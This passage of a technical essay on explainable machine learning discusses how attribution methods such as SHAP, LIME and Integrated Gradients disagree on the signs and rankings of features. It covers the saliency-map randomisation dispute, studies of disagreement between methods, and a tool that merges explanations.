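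The objection is right about readers. If an applicant takes the blue bar for income to mean that earning more would hurt, the bank can't defend its chart by saying that the bar was correct relative to the average applicant. Printing the baseline in a corner probably won't help much, because few people use it.

But the chart is at fault, and counting the conflict as an error by one of the methods wouldn't fix it. If the bank switched from SHAP to the gradient, the bar for income would turn red, and the applicant might conclude that their income had helped them compared with other people. It would help more to put the question each method answers into words. The bank could write "Your income is below average, which lowered your score by 0.8 points" and "A higher income would raise your score". An applicant can read both sentences without seeing a contradiction, although the bank should test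 the wording on applicants first.

The freedom to choose a question can also be abused. Koenen and Wright warn that people could use the baseline to manipulate a chart in favour of chosen features. A bank that wanted to avoid complaints about income could measure it from zero and report +1.2, then measure debt from the average and report +1.0. Both numbers would be correct, but nothing would appear to count against the applicant. To prevent this, the bank would have to fix the question and the baseline before calculating any scores, and use them for every feature and applicant.

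## What changed when signs were kept: the dispute over randomised networks

Whether a method appears to explain a model at all can depend on whether researchers keep the signs of its attributions. The clearest example is a dispute that began in 2018 over how replacing a neural network's weights with random numbers affects an explanation.

The weights hold what the network learned in training, so an explanation should change a great deal when they are randomised. If it stays the same, it can't be describing anything the network learned. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values*, applied this test to 200 photographs from ImageNet and 200 handwritten digits from MNIST. They randomised the output layer first and then worked down towards the input. After each step they explained the same image again and calculated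 the Spearman correlation between the new explanation and the original. They chose a rank correlation because they saw ranking the parts of the input as the key use of an explanation.

They found that random and trained networks produced similar explanations, both visually and by correlation. They suggested that this was because explanations mostly pick up simple features such as edges, which a network's architecture can detect even with random weights. If so, several popular methods, including Integrated Gradients, would reveal little about what a model has learned.

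### How much was sign and how much was ties

Sundararajan and Taly (2018), in *A Note About*, blamed the way the original team had compared the explanations. Both had helped to create Integrated Gradients, so they were defending their own method, and they limited their reply to that method and 50 MNIST images. They said the original team had ranked the absolute values of the scores, so the correlation could not detect reversals of sign. The correlation between the two networks' explanations was nearly 1.0 with absolute values but fell to 0.0 when the signs were kept.

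Sign doesn't account for the whole drop. MNIST digits are white on black, and about 80% of the pixels in a typical image are black. The baseline was also a black image, so Integrated Gradients gives all of these pixels a score of zero, whatever the network's weights. Ranking by magnitude puts these pixels at the bottom for both explanations, so the two rankings match over most of the image.

A short calculation shows how strong this effect is. Suppose a share z of the pixels score zero in both explanations, and the magnitudes of the remaining pixels are completely unrelated. If tied pixels get their average rank, the Spearman correlation for a large image is

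**3z / (3z + (1 − z)²)**

With half the pixels at zero, the correlation is 0.86, consistent with the value above 0.8 that Sundararajan and Taly got in a simulation. With 80% at zero, it is 0.98, and it would still be 0.97 if the two explanations ranked the non-zero pixels in exactly opposite orders. A correlation near 1 on these images is therefore almost no evidence that the explanations are alike.

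To remove the effect, Sundararajan and Taly compared only the pixels that weren't black. The correlation by magnitude then fell sharply as soon as they randomised the output layer, and levelled off at about 0.4.

| Pixels compared | By magnitude | With signs |
|---|---|---|
| All | nearly 1.0 | 0.0 |
| Only non-black | about 0.4 | about 0 (expected) |

They didn't plot the last combination, but it should also be close to zero. When an explanation has roughly as many positive scores as negative ones, a signed ranking puts the zeros in the middle, where they add almost nothing to the correlation. Keeping the signs therefore also removes almost all of the ties' effect. On these figures, ties account for about 0.6 of the original correlation and the loss of sign for the other 0.4.

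### Why the magnitudes stayed partly alike

The remaining 0.4 comes from the image. With a black baseline, Integrated Gradients multiplies each pixel's average gradient by the pixel's brightness, and randomising the network changes only the gradient. Here is an invented example with four pixels:

| Pixel | Brightness | Average gradient, trained | Average gradient, random | Score, trained | Score, random |
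|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | +0.5 | +0.3 | +0.50 | +0.30 |
| 2 | 0.8 | −0.4 | +0.3 | −0.32 | +0.24 |
| 3 | 0.2 | +0.6 | −0.5 | +0.12 | −0.10 |
| 4 | 0 | −0.3 | +0.7 | 0 | 0 |

Both networks rank the pixels 1, 2, 3, 4 by magnitude, so the correlation is 1. When the signs are kept, it is 0.2. Brightness is never negative, so the sign of each score comes entirely from the gradient, while the magnitude comes partly from the picture. Sundararajan and Taly multiplied each image of a real digit separately by two sets of random numbers and compared the non-black pixels of the two results by magnitude. The average correlation was 0.424, about the level at which the correlation for the randomised networks had levelled off.

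A signed correlation of 0.0 could be misleading because it is an average over images. If randomising the network reversed every sign in half of the explanations and changed nothing in the others, the correlations would be −1 and +1 and would average zero. *Playing the network backward* (2026) still ranks pixels by absolute value in this test because the original and randomised attributions may follow different sign conventions. But reversing every sign in an explanation can't account for the MNIST result, because the magnitudes would stay the same and their correlation over the non-black pixels would be 1 instead of 0.4. Sundararajan and Taly's pictures also show some parts of a figure 8 changing sign while others don't.

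Neither correlation measures the overall size of the scores. The scores sum to the change in output from the baseline, and this total approached zero as Sundararajan and Taly randomised the network. Someone who saw the total would have known that the network no longer recognised the digit.

Their reply claims only that the original experiment hadn't shown attribution methods to be untrustworthy, not that the methods are trustworthy.

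### What the original team reported next

Later that year, the original team included its work in a longer paper, *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues, 2018), which the team said addressed the reply. The paper reported the Spearman correlation both with and without absolute values. For Integrated Gradients and gradient times input, the correlation with absolute values stayed high as the team randomised the image classifier Inception v3, but the signed correlation went to zero almost as soon as they had randomised the top layers. They wrote that randomising the weights "disrupts the sign of the map".

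The verdict on Integrated Gradients changed accordingly. The first paper had listed it among the methods whose explanations barely changed. The second classed it as mixed because its explanations look similar but have very different signed rankings. Guided backpropagation, which sets negative gradients to zero as it works back through the network, failed outright, as did the related method Guided GradCAM. The plain gradient and GradCAM passed.

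Some measures of similarity stayed high even when signs were kept. Adebayo and colleagues also used two measures that compare the local structure and the pattern of edges in two pictures. They calculated both without taking absolute values, and Integrated Gradients maps still looked similar before and after the network was randomised. All the measures gave values close to zero when an Integrated Gradients map was compared with random noise, so the similarity was real. Both maps contained the outline of the object in the photograph.

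They confirmed this by multiplying a fixed image by random numbers in place of a gradient, and concluded that the input's structure dominates the product, especially when much of the image is blank. They found further support by training networks on images with shuffled labels, so that the networks could only memorise the answers. The Integrated Gradients maps changed mainly in sign, while the shape of the input remained visible.

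By this point the two sides agreed on most of the facts but disagreed about what to conclude from them. Adebayo and colleagues were concerned about how people read the maps, and an analyst shown only magnitudes could easily mistake a random network's map for a trained one's. Sundararajan and Taly proposed showing positive and negative scores separately, though they accepted that researchers still had to find out how viewers would interpret such pictures. Both positions are reasonable, but the evidence makes it harder to justify judging Integrated Gradients by magnitude alone. The ranking depends partly on the image's brightness, so a pixel may rank high only because it is bright.

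In *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021) measured the effect of the multiplication by leaving it out. Without it, the structural similarity between the original and randomised maps for photographs was almost half as high, and the maps looked random from the third layer onwards. But the method then gives slopes instead of contributions, so a developer who made this change only to pass the test would no longer learn what each pixel added.

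They also found that text gives different results. In a language model that classified film reviews, each word is represented by a long list of numbers, and researchers usually add the scores for those numbers to get one score per word. Positive and negative scores largely cancel in the sum, so little of the input's structure remains. Integrated Gradients changed substantially after randomisation with or without the multiplication, so the original finding was partly specific to images.

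### Why image researchers use absolute values

Dropping signs makes sense when displaying gradients for photographs. *SmoothGrad* (2017) points out that the sign of a pixel's gradient can depend on whether an object is lighter or darker than its background. Brightening the pixels of a dark ball on a bright background would make the ball harder to see, so their gradient is negative, while the gradient for a white ball on a dark background is positive. A viewer who took negative scores as evidence against "ball" would misread the picture of the dark ball.

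Suppose, for example, that a toy classifier's score for "ball" is the difference in brightness between the ball and the background, on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Image | Score | Gradient for the ball | Effect of painting over the ball |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dark ball (0.2) on bright background (0.9) | 0.7 | −1 | falls to 0 |
| White ball (0.9) on dark background (0.2) | 0.7 | +1 | falls to 0 |

The gradient's sign differs between the images, although the ball is equally important in both. The gradient's absolute value is the same, which is why it makes a clearer picture. But the ambiguity is in the slope, not in the ball's contribution, which is +0.7 in both images when the background colour is the baseline. With a black baseline the signs differ again, because Integrated Gradients would give the dark ball −0.2 and the white ball +0.9.

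*SmoothGrad* recommends keeping the sign, rather than taking absolute values, for some datasets such as MNIST, where the digits are always white and a positive gradient therefore indicates evidence for the class. Sundararajan and Taly used MNIST to show how much the sign mattered. *SmoothGrad* also warns about multiplying gradients by pixel values, because a black pixel has a value of zero and can never show up on the map. If a classifier relied entirely on a black ball, the map would leave the ball blank. The same multiplication produced the tied zeros in the MNIST experiment.

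The argument about dark and light objects also has little force in a randomisation test. It explains why signs vary between photographs, but the test compares two explanations of the same photograph. The object is equally dark in both, so any change in a pixel's sign must come from the network. Absolute values can therefore be wrong for this comparison even when they are better for displaying an explanation.

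### Did the signs describe the network correctly?

A sign can depend on the network's weights and still be wrong about what a pixel does. A year before the dispute, Ancona and colleagues found reasons to distrust the signs that gradient-based methods give on large image networks. They picked 100 random groups of features in an input, set each group to zero, and recorded how much the output changed. They then correlated these changes with the sum of each group's attributions, and repeated the test for different group sizes and about a thousand inputs per dataset. If an attribution gives many pixels the wrong sign, its sums will predict the changes poorly.

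On simpler networks, the correlation was close to 1 for at least some group sizes. Removing the pixels with negative scores made the output rise, so those scores reflected a real effect. But on Inception V3, Ancona and colleagues concluded that all the gradient-based methods they tested (gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and two related methods) had low accuracy in predicting the sign, which also made the maps look speckled. Their measure mixes sign with size, and they didn't report how many individual signs were wrong, so the result gives reason to doubt the signs but doesn't provide an error rate.

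One explanation from later research is gradient shattering, in which the gradient of a deep network can fluctuate from point to point almost like random noise. The slope at a single point may then be correct for a tiny change in a pixel but a poor guide to the effect of removing the pixel.

Noise can pass the randomisation test, which also casts doubt on what passing means. In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) proved that uncorrelated noise gets the best possible result on both the Spearman correlation and the measure of local structure, as long as the expected similarity between two explanations isn't negative. A program that drew each pixel's score at random would have a signed correlation of 0.0, the same as Integrated Gradients on MNIST. That result removes one reason to reject Integrated Gradients, but it isn't evidence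 that the signs are right.

### How researchers treat the test now

Binder and colleagues accept the principle behind the test but think that results based on absolute values may have been skewed for methods whose signs carry meaning. They advise using the test only to check whether randomisation affects an explanation at all, not to rank the methods that pass. Their experiments on 1,000 ImageNet photographs show why. Guided backpropagation did worse than the gradient, gradient times input and Integrated Gradients on the randomisation test. But when they blurred the regions that each method scored highest, the regions guided backpropagation picked out mattered much more to the prediction.

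They also showed that a correct explanation shouldn't change completely when someone randomises only the upper layers. The lower layers still respond strongly to some parts of the image and hardly at all to others. Multiplying these responses by random weights centred on zero usually leaves the strong ones as large contributions, but each is as likely to be negative as positive. Suppose two equally large groups of units feed into a randomised layer, and every unit in one group is ten times as active as any in the other. When the active group's contribution is positive, the weaker group has at most about a 3% chance of exceeding it. This helps explain why signs changed so much more than magnitudes in 2018. Some of the similarity that had looked like a failure of the methods accurately described a partly randomised network.

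The task also affects the result. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) used images that contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and trained networks to identify only one of them. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the relevant object, and their maps clearly differed from those of a random network, so guided backpropagation, which had failed in 2018, passed. In a photograph with a single object, a random network's map may resemble the trained one's because there is nothing else to outline.

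Hedström, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *A Fresh Look at Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, tried to repair the test in two ways. One was to average each explanation over 50 noisy copies of the image before comparing. Gradient-based methods then looked less sensitive to randomisation, so noise in their original explanations had helped them to pass. The largest gap between methods shrank modestly, from about 0.38 to 0.34 on one network and from 0.50 to 0.46 on another.

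The other version sorts each map's scores into bins, calculates the entropy of the resulting histogram, and checks whether entropy rises when the network is randomised, rather than comparing the two maps pixel by pixel. Hedström and colleagues list keeping the signs as an advantage. The method separates positive from negative scores, but it can't show whether the signs are the right way round, because reversing them all mirrors the histogram without changing its entropy.

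Papers from 2026 still disagree about whether to keep signs. *Playing the network backward* drops them, while *Hidden Monotonicity* keeps them and treats the randomisation test as a supplementary check. *Hidden Monotonicity* also shows that a method can fail the test even when signs are kept. In its experiments, randomising the last three layers of an image classifier produced SplitLRP maps that still had a signed Spearman correlation of about 1.00 with the originals.

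The measure of similarity can matter as much as the sign. *qZACH-ViT* (2026) compared maps from six methods before and after full randomisation, with 28 maps for each. Three of them show the problem:

| Method | Cosine similarity | Rank correlation | Overlap of top 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.999 | −0.076 | 0.096 |
| The model's built-in explanation | 0.963 | −0.163 | 0.109 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.628 | 0.086 | 0.225 |

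RISE hardly changed by cosine similarity but changed completely by the overlap of the top 10%, where chance is about 0.10. Integrated Gradients changed the most of the six methods by cosine similarity, but by overlap it changed less than four of the other methods did. Smooth maps inflate the cosine because two maps with similar positive values everywhere are almost parallel as vectors, even if their highest points are in different places.

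Sarpong and Commey regard passing the randomisation test as necessary but not sufficient for an explanation, since a method can pass and still be uninformative. This reading of the evidence is sensible, provided the comparison is fair to the method.

Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) made a fairer comparison in *GNN-VIEW*, a study of weather forecasting. They explained forecasts from a neural network with about 4.8 million input values, most of which had almost no effect on any one prediction. They rejected the Spearman correlation because all those near-zero scores would inflate it, much as the black pixels had on MNIST. Instead, they used the Pearson correlation to compare signed scores and a separate rank correlation to compare the order of the input variables by total magnitude. They also randomised the model five times and compared the random versions with one another to estimate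 how similar two unrelated explanations might look. For a forecast made during Hurricane Laura in 2020, Integrated Gradients explanations of the trained model always resembled those of the random models less than the random models' explanations resembled one another, in both the signed maps and the rankings.

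## How often methods disagree on order and on sign, and which disagreement users mind

The dispute over randomised networks was about using one method to explain two networks. In practice, people more often use two methods to explain the same prediction, and the explanations may differ in order, sign or both. Krishna and colleagues established a framework for studying these conflicts by interviewing data scientists about what counts as a disagreement, measuring how much six methods disagreed, and asking people to choose between conflicting explanations.

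### What data scientists count as a disagreement

The 25 interviewees worked at three American companies in technology and financial services. All of them used methods such as LIME and SHAP in their daily work, and 22 said they almost always applied more than one method to the same prediction. When asked what makes two explanations disagree, they mentioned four things:

| Difference between the explanations | Interviewees who counted it |
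|---|---|
| Different top features | 21 (84%) |
| Opposite signs for top features | 19 (76%) |
| Different order among top features | 18 (72%) |
| Different order between particular features of interest | 16 (64%) |

Only one more interviewee mentioned sign than order, so the interviews don't show that either matters more. The interviewers also asked what counts as a disagreement, not which kind does the most harm.

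Of the 25 interviewees, 24 said that raw values from different methods can't be compared directly, because LIME reports the coefficients of a linear model while SHAP divides up a predicted probability. The same objection sometimes applies to signs, although it seems to favour comparing ranks and signs instead of values. A coefficient can be a slope while a SHAP value is a contribution, and the two can have opposite signs when both are correct.

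### How much six methods disagreed

Krishna and colleagues compared LIME, KernelSHAP, the plain gradient, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad. Their datasets covered 4,937 criminal defendants, 1,000 German loan applicants, news articles and photographs. For the defendants and loan applicants, they trained a logistic regression, a neural network and two kinds of tree model. They explained the tree models only with LIME and KernelSHAP, because the other four methods need gradients. For methods that rely on sampling, they generally increased the number of samples until the explanations stopped changing much, so sampling noise should account for little of the disagreement.

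On the defendant data, the plain gradient agreed strongly with SmoothGrad, and gradient times input agreed strongly with Integrated Gradients. Agreement was consistently weaker between methods in the first pair, which measure slopes, and methods in the second, which measure contributions. For the neural network, 14 of the 15 pairs of methods had a negative rank correlation for at least some defendants.

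They called a disagreement non-trivial if any of the measures other than rank correlation fell below 0.75. This cut-off is much harder to reach for some measures than for others. On the defendant data, unrelated explanations would have an average feature agreement of 0.71 but a rank agreement of 0.14. Two methods with a rank agreement of 0.5, far above chance, would still count as disagreeing.

Chance also complicates the comparison between datasets. Rank agreement was lower for the loan applicants than for the defendants, and Krishna and colleagues suggest that this is because 20 features can be arranged in more ways than seven. In a follow-up, they tested neural networks on datasets with up to 128 features, using rank correlation and pairwise rank agreement, whose expected values don't depend on the number of features. Overall agreement did not change drastically, although LIME and KernelSHAP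 correlated much less with the other methods on the largest dataset. The lower rank agreement for loan applicants may therefore be due more to the measure than to the methods.

For news articles, rank agreement among the top 11 words was below 0.1 for most pairs of methods. This measure counts only words that both methods put in the same position, though Krishna and colleagues took the result to mean disagreement on more than 90% of the top features. Methods that order words differently can still share many of them, as the plain gradient and gradient times input did with 61% of their top words. LIME's average rank correlation with the other methods was 0.273, compared with 0.113 for KernelSHAP.

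Photographs gave the highest agreement and the lowest. LIME and KernelSHAP scored whole segments of each picture, and they agreed on nearly everything:

| Measure | LIME and KernelSHAP |
|---|---|
| Feature agreement | 0.954 |
| Sign agreement | 0.922 |
| Rank agreement | 0.848 |
| Signed rank agreement | 0.819 |
| Rank correlation | 0.898 |
| Pairwise rank agreement | 0.930 |

The gradient-based methods scored individual pixels, and the rank correlation between Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad was 0.001. Krishna and colleagues suggest that agreement depends on the size of the image regions being scored. What each method measures probably matters too. LIME and KernelSHAP both estimate the effect of image segments being present or absent, while SmoothGrad measures slopes and Integrated Gradients usually measures contributions.

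LIME and KernelSHAP were no more likely to disagree on a segment's sign when they disagreed on its rank. Among the top segments that the two methods had in common, about 11% had different ranks and 3% had opposite signs. The signs matched for 96.6% of the segments with the same rank and 97.0% of those with different ranks.

### Rank conflicts in software defect prediction

Roy, Roy and colleagues (2026), in *XMENTOR*, found the same imbalance in software defect prediction. Their tool, also called XMENTOR, is a plugin for the code editor VS Code that predicts whether a change to a program is likely to introduce a defect. To see how much explanations of these predictions conflict, they applied LIME, SHAP and BreakDown to models of Java projects such as ActiveMQ and Lucene. BreakDown's scores, like SHAP's, add up to the model's prediction.

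For each pair of explanations, Roy and colleagues counted how many of the shared top features had different ranks and how many had different signs. Rank conflicts were far more common than sign conflicts, and the most common number of sign conflicts was zero. SHAP and BreakDown agreed with each other most, and LIME and BreakDown least. Roy and colleagues suggest that this is because LIME's scores don't have to add up to the prediction.

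*Why Don't XAI Techniques Agree?* (Roy, Laberge and colleagues, 2022) had already examined disagreements between explanations of defect predictions. Saumendu Roy and Banani Roy worked on both papers, so the two belong to the same line of research and don't independently confirm each other.

Methods also disagree on order in credit scoring. In a study of loan defaults, Pratama and Tseng found that SHAP and LIME shared eight of their top ten features. Kendall's correlation for those eight was 0.43, meaning the methods put 20 of the 28 pairs in the same order. The correlation was not statistically significant, but with only eight features, even fairly strong agreement may not reach significance. It also leaves out the most striking conflict, over owning a home outright, which LIME ranked first and SHAP eleventh.

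### Are rank conflicts really more common?

Rank conflicts would outnumber sign conflicts even if ranks and signs were random. Suppose two explanations have the same top five features, each with a random order and random signs. Each feature has a one in five chance of having the same rank in both and a one in two chance of having the same sign. On average, four features will conflict on rank and 2.5 on sign.

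| Features in common (all of the top k) | Rank conflicts by chance | Sign conflicts by chance | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 1.5 | 1.33 |
| 5 | 4 | 2.5 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 9 | 5 | 1.8 |

The ratio is 2(1 − 1/k), so it never reaches 2. A fair comparison divides each observed conflict rate by the rate expected by chance, so that 0 means no conflict and 1 means as much conflict as chance would produce.

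Two sets of published figures allow this calculation. The first comes from the comparison of LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs, for which the table below assumes k = 5. The second comes from the benchmark by Agarwal and colleagues, which compared SHAP with the model's coefficients on home equity loans. That benchmark also scored random explanations, and those scores can serve as the chance levels.

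| Comparison | Rank conflicts | By chance | Corrected | Sign conflicts | By chance | Corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME and KernelSHAP, photographs | 11% | 80% | 0.14 | 3% | 50% | 0.07 |
| SHAP and coefficients, home equity loans | 85% | 69% | 1.23 | 0% | 49% | 0 |

Rank conflicts remain more common than sign conflicts in both cases, though the correction reduces the ratio for photographs from more than three to one to about two to one. The home equity result is more extreme, but SHAP and the coefficients measure different things, so there was little reason to expect their rankings to match.

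The result for photographs also depends on how many scores are positive. If both methods gave positive scores to about 86% of the top segments, their signs would conflict by chance only 24% of the time. The corrected rate for signs would then be about 0.14, the same as for ranks.

The defect-prediction results can't be corrected in the same way without the exact counts, but they can still be compared with what chance would produce. With five features in common, random signs would avoid any conflict in only one comparison out of 32. The many comparisons without a sign conflict are therefore good evidence that the methods agree on direction. Frequent rank conflicts are much weaker evidence of serious disagreement about order, because random orders of five features would produce at least four conflicts about 74% of the time.

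Comparing exact ranks also exaggerates small changes. If two explanations have the same top five features, they can't disagree on the rank of just one, because a feature can't move without displacing another. A feature's sign can change without affecting the signs of the others.

Counting pairs of features avoids much of this problem. Two random rankings have a 50% chance of putting a pair in the same order, just as two random signs have a 50% chance of matching, so the two conflict rates are easier to compare. For LIME and KernelSHAP on photographs, 7% of pairs differed in order and 3% of signs conflicted. The ratio is again about two to one, although the pairs included all the segments and the signs only the top ones.

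Krishna and colleagues tried a softer version of rank agreement that gives partial credit when a feature is a few places off. They found less disagreement with it, but some of the improvement arises because partial credit raises scores even when the order is random. If two methods select the same five features and order them at random, the softer measure averages 0.68, while exact rank agreement averages 0.2.

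Other researchers already correct for chance when they compare features. *Rashomon in the Streets* (2025) uses Fleiss' kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, to measure how far models of traffic scenes agree on their top features. It ranks features by absolute SHAP value, so its kappa doesn't measure agreement on direction.

Conflict rates may also vary between models trained on the same data, so a ratio measured on one may not hold for another. *An Empirical Evaluation of the Rashomon Effect in Explainable Machine Learning* (2023) examined whether the pairs of methods that disagree most on one model also disagree most on another. The correlation between models was only about 0.65 for disagreement about top features, and it was similar for disagreement about signs on all but one dataset.

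### Why order changes more easily than sign

A small change in a score can alter a feature's rank without changing its sign. If two features score 0.30 and 0.29, raising the second by 0.02 swaps their ranks, but its score would have to fall by more than 0.29 to change sign. Features in the top k have the largest magnitudes, so their signs are relatively stable, while their ranks may depend on tiny differences.

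A single method can rank features differently each time it is run. *Explanation Multiplicity in SHAP* (2026) ran KernelSHAP five times on the same predictions from a transformer model. On two datasets, the leading feature came first in 96–97% of the runs. On a third, GMSC, it came first in only 70.2% when the researchers drew the comparison data at random, and 80.3% with a better sampling method. The order changed even where the explanations were numerically close overall. Some differences in order between two methods could therefore be differences that also appear between runs of either method alone.

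In the binning experiment from *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, SHAP scores shifted by up to about 5% of the total attribution, which was enough to reorder features in the middle of the ranking but not the top three.

Signs become less reliable further down the ranking. Brankovic and colleagues used SHAP to explain a neural network and a tree model that made the same hospital predictions, then compared the signs:

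| Prediction | Leading feature | Top five | All features |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readmission | 0.97 | 0.75 | 0.41 |
| Deterioration on the ward | 0.99 | 0.86 | 0.58 |

These figures compare two models, not two explanation methods, so some differences may correctly reflect how the models work. Still, we would expect this pattern if small scores change sign easily. The pattern also means that a study of only the top few features will find fewer sign conflicts than a study of all features.

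A sign conflict between top features is therefore rarer than a rank conflict, but it usually requires a larger difference in scores. Two methods that rank a bankruptcy second and third may differ by only a fraction of a point in how they score it, while two that score it at +18 and −18 differ by 36 points.

Methods may agree on sign and still be wrong. *Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) found that LIME and SHAP identified the top features correctly in most cases, but neither fully captured the direction of change when features were altered.

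### Which conflict people mind more

When Roy and colleagues surveyed 42 people, 85% said that rank conflicts were the most problematic kind of disagreement. The interviews by Krishna and colleagues showed a much less clear preference, with sign and order almost equal. The two results are compatible, because someone can count both as disagreements and still find one worse.

The survey is limited evidence about software developers in general. Roy and colleagues recruited 22 participants through professional contacts and referrals, and the other 20 through Facebook and LinkedIn groups. The largest groups were academics (16) and software engineers (14). All participants had to know about explanation methods already, so the sample provides little evidence about people who have never used one.

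The choice of examples could also have influenced the answers, because participants looked at examples of conflicts before saying which kind was worst. In the paper's example, a table comparing LIME and SHAP, four of the five features have different ranks, but only one has opposite signs. The table labels a second feature, the number of added lines, as a sign conflict, although both of its scores are positive (0.06 and 0.01). Anyone who learned about the problem from a table like this would see order as the main difficulty.

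Rank conflicts matter to developers because, as Roy and colleagues point out, developers use rankings to decide what to inspect first. A developer with time to check only two things is worse off if the methods disagree about which two. Developers can also read the code, so a wrong sign may do them less harm than it would do a loan applicant. One participant called rank conflicts severe for a different reason, saying that different methods capture different aspects of a model's behaviour. That explains why methods disagree, but it applies equally to signs, so it doesn't show why rank conflicts would be worse.

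Krishna and colleagues also studied how people choose between conflicting explanations. They recruited 13 academics and 12 people from industry, and 12 of the 25 had taken part in the earlier interviews. Each participant saw five pairs of explanations for predictions about criminal defendants, with coloured bars for all seven features. Participants judged that the explanations mostly or completely disagreed in 68% of cases.

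This percentage doesn't estimate how often explanations conflict in ordinary work, because the researchers selected the examples. The main text says they chose examples with high disagreement, but the appendix says they chose the ones with the highest rank correlation. The main text also says that red bars were negative, while the instructions shown to participants said that red was positive.

The responses fit the division between slopes and contributions. Everyone who compared the plain gradient with SmoothGrad thought the two agreed at least to some extent, and everyone who compared the gradient with Integrated Gradients thought the two disagreed. But each pair could differ in order, sign and bar length at the same time, so the study can't show which difference people noticed.

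When participants saw a disagreement, they chose KernelSHAP 66.7% of the time it was on offer and gradient times input only 7.0%. In 38% of cases they said that the choice depended on something else. Their reasons fell into three main groups:

- **The method's reputation (33%):** they preferred its theory, its stability or a more recent paper.
- **Their own intuition (32%):** one explanation looked more plausible.
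- **The type of data (23%):** they considered LIME and SHAP better suited to tables.

Signs influenced some of the intuitive choices. One participant doubted an explanation because it seemed "unlikely that all features contributed to a positive classification". The suspicion is reasonable, but a model can behave this way, and rejecting the explanation on that basis puts how convincing it looks ahead of how faithful it is to the model.

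Few participants checked explanations against the model. Of the 14 who said they met disagreements in their work, seven relied on personal rules of thumb, five had no clear way of deciding, and two suggested measuring fidelity. The paper's headline figure of 86% who used ad hoc rules or were unsure refers to 12 of these 14 people, not all 25 participants.

### Merging explanations by rank and then by sign

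XMENTOR avoids asking developers to choose by merging the three explanations into one. It does this in four steps:

1. It sets the length of the list, k, at three, five or ten, depending on how many features the model has.
2. For each place in the ranking, it takes the feature that the methods most often put there. If this yields too few features, it adds others by a looser rule.
3. It keeps a feature only if all three methods give it the same sign. If too few features survive, it accepts a majority.
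4. If more than k features remain, it keeps the top k.

Roy and colleagues illustrate the rule with seven features and k = 5:

| Place | LIME | SHAP | BreakDown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | F1 (+) | F1 (+) | F1 (+) |
| 2 | F2 (−) | F3 (−) | F3 (+) |
| 3 | F3 (+) | F2 (+) | F2 (−) |
| 4 | F5 (−) | F6 (+) | F5 (−) |
| 5 | F4 (+) | F5 (−) | F4 (−) |
| 6 | F6 (0) | F7 (0) | F6 (0) |
| 7 | F7 (0) | F4 (0) | F7 (0) |

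The merged list is F1, F3, F2, F5, F6. LIME and BreakDown both put F4 fifth, but it drops out because the three methods give it different signs (plus, zero and minus), so no sign has a majority. F6 takes its place, so the merged explanation presents F6 as one of the five most important features even though LIME and BreakDown both give it a score of zero.

Under the tool's rule, a disagreement about rank usually changes a feature's position, while a disagreement about sign can remove the feature altogether. The survey participants, however, said that rank disagreements were worse.

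Removing a feature can also hide a disagreement that matters. A developer may have more need to see a feature that two methods score highly but with opposite signs than one with a small score that all the methods agree on. XMENTOR does let users open the original explanations, and its tooltips show how consistent the methods are. Agreement among most of the methods isn't evidence that an explanation is faithful, especially when SHAP and BreakDown have so much in common.

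Of the 37 participants who installed the plugin, 33 said they would definitely recommend it, and about 86% preferred the merged explanations as their default view. Roy and colleagues acknowledge that they measured perceptions, not whether people made more accurate decisions. They also had GPT-5 rate the explanations for clarity, completeness and relevance on a five-point scale. XMENTOR's scores were within 0.13 points of SHAP's on all three, and SHAP scored slightly higher on clarity.

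### Training a model so that its explanations agree

Schwarzschild and colleagues changed the model instead of the explanations, training neural networks both to predict accurately and to give similar attributions under the plain gradient and Integrated Gradients.

On California housing data, pairwise rank agreement between the two methods rose from 87% to 96% on cases the network hadn't seen. Agreement also rose between methods not used in the training. For example, agreement between SmoothGrad and LIME rose from 56% to 79%.

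Sign agreement rose too. Schwarzschild and colleagues report improvements on all six measures and for every pair of methods they tested. Some of the increase in sign agreement may only reflect greater overlap in top features.

The Pearson correlation in the training objective probably helped with signs too, although it had a weight of only 0.25 in most experiments.

The cost in accuracy was modest. The table shows the percentage of correct predictions when accuracy and agreement had equal weight in training:

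| Dataset | Linear model | Ordinary network | Network trained for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bank marketing | 74.4 | 79.1 | 79.0 |
| California housing | 81.5 | 84.9 | 83.2 |
| Electricity | 73.3 | 81.3 | 80.1 |

Training for agreement made the networks behave more like linear models. Schwarzschild and colleagues then tried weight decay, a standard technique that also made the networks more linear but barely improved agreement. This makes sense because slopes and contributions can differ in sign and ranking even in a perfectly linear model.

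Their version of Integrated Gradients may have measured average slopes. It already agreed closely with the plain gradient before the special training, whereas Krishna and colleagues found strong disagreement between the two. If so, the training increased agreement between two methods that were measuring nearly the same thing.

To check that the explanations were still informative, the researchers added random features to the data and counted how often at least one appeared in the top five. For LIME on the electricity data, the rate fell from 11.8% to 9.1% after training for agreement. Most of the other rates also fell or changed little, but for SHAP on the housing data the rate rose from 8.7% to 20.4%, even though SHAP agreed better with the other methods after training. Random selection would have produced a rate above 98%, so the explanations still carried information.

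## Important features that have no single direction

A feature can rank first in importance and still have no overall direction, even when two methods agree on its sign in every prediction. Outdoor temperature, for example, may be the best predictor of a home's electricity use. But warmer weather lowers use in winter, when people heat their homes, and raises it in summer, when they run the air conditioning.

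### A curved effect

Kim and colleagues prove that one feature can have a larger mean absolute SHAP value than another but a smaller coefficient in the linear model that best fits the predictions. The more important feature's coefficient can even be zero, in which case it has no sign to indicate a direction.

The proof uses a model with one curved effect and one straight effect. A simple version is

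**f = (X₁² − 1) + 0.5X₂**

where X₁ and X₂ are independent and both follow a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.

1. The model adds two separate effects that each average zero, so the SHAP values are the effects themselves, X₁² − 1 and 0.5X₂.
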